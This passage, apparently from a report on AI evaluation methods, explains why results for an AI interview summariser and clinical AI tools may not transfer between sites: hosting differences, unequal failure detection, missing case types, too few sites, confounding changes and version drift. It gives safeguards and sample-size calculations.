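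With language models, differences between sites are less visible. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) used *IB²*, a testing method from the company Iterate.ai, to run the same model on 128 office tasks through different hosting companies. The model scored 26 through one host and 62 through another. The first host rejected requests with more than four images, and some tasks needed 13. The second cut off very long answers. The team ran each set-up only once, so it can't say how much chance contributed to the gap. But a council whose host cuts off long outputs could get drafts that leave out the end of an interview, while its neighbour uses a model of the same name without trouble.

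Stenstrom and colleagues define a system by eight things: the model, the host, the numerical precision, the reasoning setting, the limits on inputs and outputs, the tools, the required output format and the surrounding test software. A council's equivalent of the test software would be its own software integration. Logging all eight takes very little effort, but evaluators can tell from a log only that two configurations differ, not whether the difference matters.

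A fixed test set can help show whether the installation causes the difference between councils. Evaluators run the same 500 recordings through every council's installation and mark the drafts. If 6% of the drafts fail at the councils that paste by hand and 2% fail at the others, the installation is at fault. If 2% fail at both, the cause is probably the councils' cases or how they record them. Sending audio files straight to the software bypasses each council's microphones, so evaluators should also play some recordings aloud in an interview room.

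The test set can't correct for differences in how staff use the output. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed a programme in which regional networks of English hospitals each chose their own AI. Of the ten networks they studied, six chose one supplier, three chose another and one was still deciding. The networks also differed in the ages of patients they included and in which staff could see the AI's results. Comparing the two suppliers would mean comparing six networks with three, however many hospitals each network contained.

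### Some sites notice more of their failures

Two councils each have a true failure rate of 4%, or 40 bad drafts per 1,000. Officers at the first council notice a quarter of the bad drafts and record 10, while officers at the second notice three-quarters and record 30. The recorded rates are 1% and 3%, so the second council looks three times as bad as the first. Both also appear to meet the 3% limit, although their true rate exceeds it.

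Unequal detection can reverse a ranking. If the first council's true rate were 6%, it would record 1.5%, still half the rate the better council records. The usual sign of unequal detection is that councils that check more drafts, or have recently trained their staff, report more failures. When this happens, the average, the ranking and the estimate of tau are all unreliable.

Proportional changes within a council may still be accurate. If the first council's true rate halves from 4% to 2%, its recorded rate halves from 1% to 0.5%. The comparison holds only if officers keep noticing the same share of failures. A new system can change that share, as probably happened with recorded adverse events in the veterans' opioid trial.

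Hospitals often miss failures. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), traced cases of harm that the office had identified in an earlier investigation. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events, and 49% of the events were missing from the hospitals' reporting systems. Staff often did not count an event as harm, because their hospital defined harm narrowly.

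External registers can be even less complete. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and that they reported five. These are totals for all the hospitals, so they don't show how much detection varied between them. But if hospitals define harm differently, their counts are unlikely to be comparable.

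The inspector general's office could find the missing events because it had looked for harm itself. Evaluators of the summariser could likewise draw 200 drafts at random from each council, remove the council's name, mix the drafts and have one team mark them all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this kind of blinded marking, with a check that assessors agree.

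Evaluators should use the failure rate in the central sample directly, rather than use the sample only to correct each council's own figures, because that correction would be imprecise. At a true failure rate of 4%, central assessors would find about eight bad drafts in 200. If the council had recorded two of them, its estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 65%.

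Using several language models as the central assessors would still require people who know the work. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, eight of nine models agreed on an answer to a medical billing question that contradicted the official source.

### Missing kinds of case

Overlap fails if the new council handles cases that the studied councils did not have. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the council's records with the study's, as long as they also count the cases the study left out. One of the Swiss screening sites had a machine that was incompatible with the AI until September 2023, so Blum and colleagues excluded all 4,256 of its examinations, 15% of their initial sample. A site with that machine could learn very little from the results.

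The study's failure rates still hold for the kinds of case it included, and they may be enough for a decision. The council described earlier holds 5% of its interviews by telephone. If the system fails in 2% of the rest, those failures add 1.9 percentage points to the overall rate. Telephone interviews could then fail up to 22% of the time before the overall rate passed 3%.

The council could stage 50 telephone interviews and run them through the system. If five drafts failed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 22%, just within the limit. But staged calls may be easier than real ones, and residents who telephone might reasonably object to a failure rate of 22%. The department should set a separate limit for any group it particularly wants to protect.

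### Too few sites to estimate the spread

To clear the summariser at an average of 2%, the department needs to know that tau is below about 0.21. Few studies can establish that, and tau was still very uncertain in the Kenyan trial, even with 16 clinics. If the lowest and highest plausible values of tau lead to different decisions, the study has too few sites to predict the result at a new one. The average across the studied sites and each site's own rate are still useful.

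Adding sites is usually a better remedy than marking more drafts at the same ones. For a fixed total number of drafts, the estimate of tau is most precise when chance variation at each site is about as large as the real differences between sites. With an average of 2% and a tau of 0.5, this happens at about 200 drafts per council, so evaluators who already mark that many should spend any extra money on more councils. A few weeks of silent running at each extra council would produce enough drafts, and its staff would not need training to use them.

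### Other changes arrive with the system

A lottery for start dates can't separate the effect of the summariser from the effect of something else that always begins on the same day. Suppose the tool alone shortens housing decisions by half a week, and half the councils also hire temporary staff when it arrives, which saves another week and a half. Councils that hire will save two weeks and the others half a week, an average of 1.25 weeks, although the tool is equally useful everywhere.

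As in an unrandomised rollout, the warning sign is an improvement in work that doesn't use the tool, such as decisions that involve no interview. The effect of the tool itself can't then be isolated. The estimate for the whole package is still valid, and so is the failure rate, because assessors can mark the AI's drafts regardless of how many staff a council has.

Ramsay and colleagues found changes of this kind in the English hospital programme. One network used the programme to move its hospitals onto a common system for storing scans. Another introduced standard codes for X-ray reports, including one that called for an urgent CT scan within 72 hours. If patients there got CT scans sooner, the codes might have contributed as much as the AI.

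The programme's start dates also slipped. The AI was due to enter clinical use in December 2023, but the first hospitals started in May 2024, and only 43 of the 66 hospital trusts were using it by June 2025. The reasons included overstretched staff and differences in local IT. Even if a lottery had set the original dates, organisations with more spare capacity would have tended to start earlier. The *Principles* recommend that the main analysis should follow the assigned groups, whatever participants actually did, so the councils should be compared by the dates drawn in the lottery. This keeps the comparison fair, although councils that start late will make the effect of using the tool look smaller.

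The easiest protection is to make any other changes at every council before the first measurements. If all 20 adopt a new form or reporting code by then, it can't account for what happens when they start using the summariser. Where that isn't possible, each council should at least log the date of every change.

### The system has been replaced

By the time a study ends, the supplier may be selling a different model, even if the name is the same. *AusClinBench* warns that a later run under the same model name "is not the same measurement". Evaluators need to know the version, settings, host and date. If these have changed, the failure rate and effect found in the study no longer describe the system on offer, although the results from councils without the system are still useful.

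Results can also go out of date when only the surroundings change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, silently ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites in two screening services. They had set its thresholds using older images, mostly from 2016. In the first weeks, the AI would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

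One likely cause is newer X-ray machines. In the older images, the AI had called back 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also suggest changes in the patients and in how human readers worked. The AI ranked cases by risk about equally well in both periods, with an AUROC of 0.98 in each. So the earlier study was a good guide to how well the AI would rank cases, but not to how many women it would call back.

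The *Principles* advise readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general, and suggest a standard form for stating the result. With invented figures, the statement for the summariser might read: "In housing interviews at 20 volunteer councils over 50 weeks, access to version 3, connected to the case-management software, reduced bad notes by 12 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 5 to 19) compared with officers' own notes. Claims about other versions, installations or councils need further evidence."

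Taken literally, this would make every result expire at the next update. It is better to use the fixed test set to find which updates matter. Suppose a new version fails on ten recordings that the old one handled correctly, and corrects none of the old one's failures. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 500 tests, so the new version is almost certainly worse. Six new failures and four corrections would be very weak evidence that either version is better. A good result on the test set would support continuing to use the old failure rate, but not the old estimate of the system's effect.

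### Signs and safeguards

| Condition | Sign in the data | Conclusion lost | What survives | Cheapest safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration differs by site | Each configuration appears at only one kind of site | Whether place or system causes the differences | The average for this mix of sites | Logged settings and a fixed test set run at every site |
| Unequal detection | Sites that check more report more failures | The average, the ranking and tau | Proportional changes within a site, if detection is steady | Central review of a common blinded sample |
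| Missing kinds of case | The new site has cases that the study lacked or excluded | A single overall rate for the new site | Rates for the kinds of case studied | Staged examples added to the test set |
| Too few sites | Plausible values of tau lead to different decisions | The prediction for a new site | The average and each site's own rate | Short silent runs at extra sites |
| Other changes on the start date | Work that the system doesn't touch changes too | The effect of the system itself | The failure rate and the effect of the whole package | Other changes made everywhere before the first measurements |
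| System replaced | The logged version or settings differ from those on offer | The current failure rate and effect | Results without the system | Frozen versions, with the test set rerun after any change |

A department that can't afford all of these should begin with the settings log. Assessors can mark the recordings and drafts a year later if the department keeps them, but by then nobody may be able to work out which prompt a council was using.

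### Checking the system at each site

A department can reply that variation is itself a finding. The department learns from an interval of 0.8% to 5.2% that it shouldn't approve the summariser for every council at once, and that each council should run the summariser silently and mark some of its drafts before officers rely on it.

Studies of other systems support local checks. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns hospitals not to copy one another's thresholds or prompts without calibrating them on local cases. It also says that testing before launch can't replace monitoring afterwards. The study mainly used one small language model and simulated patients, so it can't establish how large the problem is elsewhere.

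Differences between sites may also be due to chance. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, a tutorial on drug trials, recommend testing whether an effect really varies before treating groups differently. Even real variation is not always usable. In an HIV trial they reanalysed, evidence that the effect varied did not lead to a useful rule for choosing each patient's treatment.

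This advice is sensible for a department considering withholding the summariser from, say, all rural councils, but it is a poor reason to skip local checks. The usual test often misses real differences when there are few councils, and an unnecessary check does much less harm than an undetected bad installation.

### Sites with few cases

Local checks are hardest where a site has few cases. Suppose a small council marks 100 drafts. On that evidence alone, it can be 95% confident of meeting the 3% limit only if it finds no failures. If its true failure rate were 2%, it would find none only 13% of the time, and it would need about 1,600 drafts to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 3%. If its true rate were 1%, it would need about 350.

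The study of 20 councils can help here, even though it couldn't clear the system by itself. If the small council is comparable with those 20, analysts can combine its count with their distribution of failure rates:

| Local result | Chance that the council's true rate is above 3% |
|---|---|
| No local check | 20% |
| 0 failures in 100 drafts | 3% |
| 1 failure | 7% |
| 3 failures | 24% |
| 5 failures | 53% |

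These figures treat the average of 2% and the tau of 0.5 as known. They would be too reassuring if the new council's installation were worse than any of the 20.

Some checks need far more cases than a small site has. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines a score that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, at one large and two small hospitals in Tennessee. By a standard guideline, the small hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 cases to recalibrate the score, but they averaged 3,187 and 905 a year. At their 2024 patient numbers, collecting enough cases would take about three and a half years at one and almost ten at the other.

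Recalibrating with the small hospitals' own cases brought the predictions closer to the truth on average but made them less stable. Combining all three hospitals' data hardly helped, because the large hospital supplied about nine-tenths or more of the cases. Brown and colleagues also tried repeating the small hospitals' cases until they had enough, although copies add no information about patients a hospital has never seen. Repeating cases worked at the larger of the two but not at the smaller, where each case had to appear about 17 times.

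Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty even at busy sites. The London mammography study included 9,266 women but only 73 cancers, or about six per site. Kelly and colleagues estimate that evaluators need 150 to 200 cancers in each group of patients to tell whether the share of cancers the AI detects is within five percentage points of a human reader's. At the study's pace, an average site would take about four years to reach 150 cancers even with all its patients counted as one group, and by then it would probably have a new version of the software.

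A small council can still use 100 drafts to catch a serious problem. If it stops whenever it finds more than three failures, it will detect a true failure rate of 10% about 99 times in 100, but a rate of 4% only about 57 times in 100. Several small councils with the same configuration and similar cases could pool their drafts to detect failure rates that are too high by a smaller margin. Until they have enough drafts, officers could replay the recording before filing any note that a resident's home depends on.
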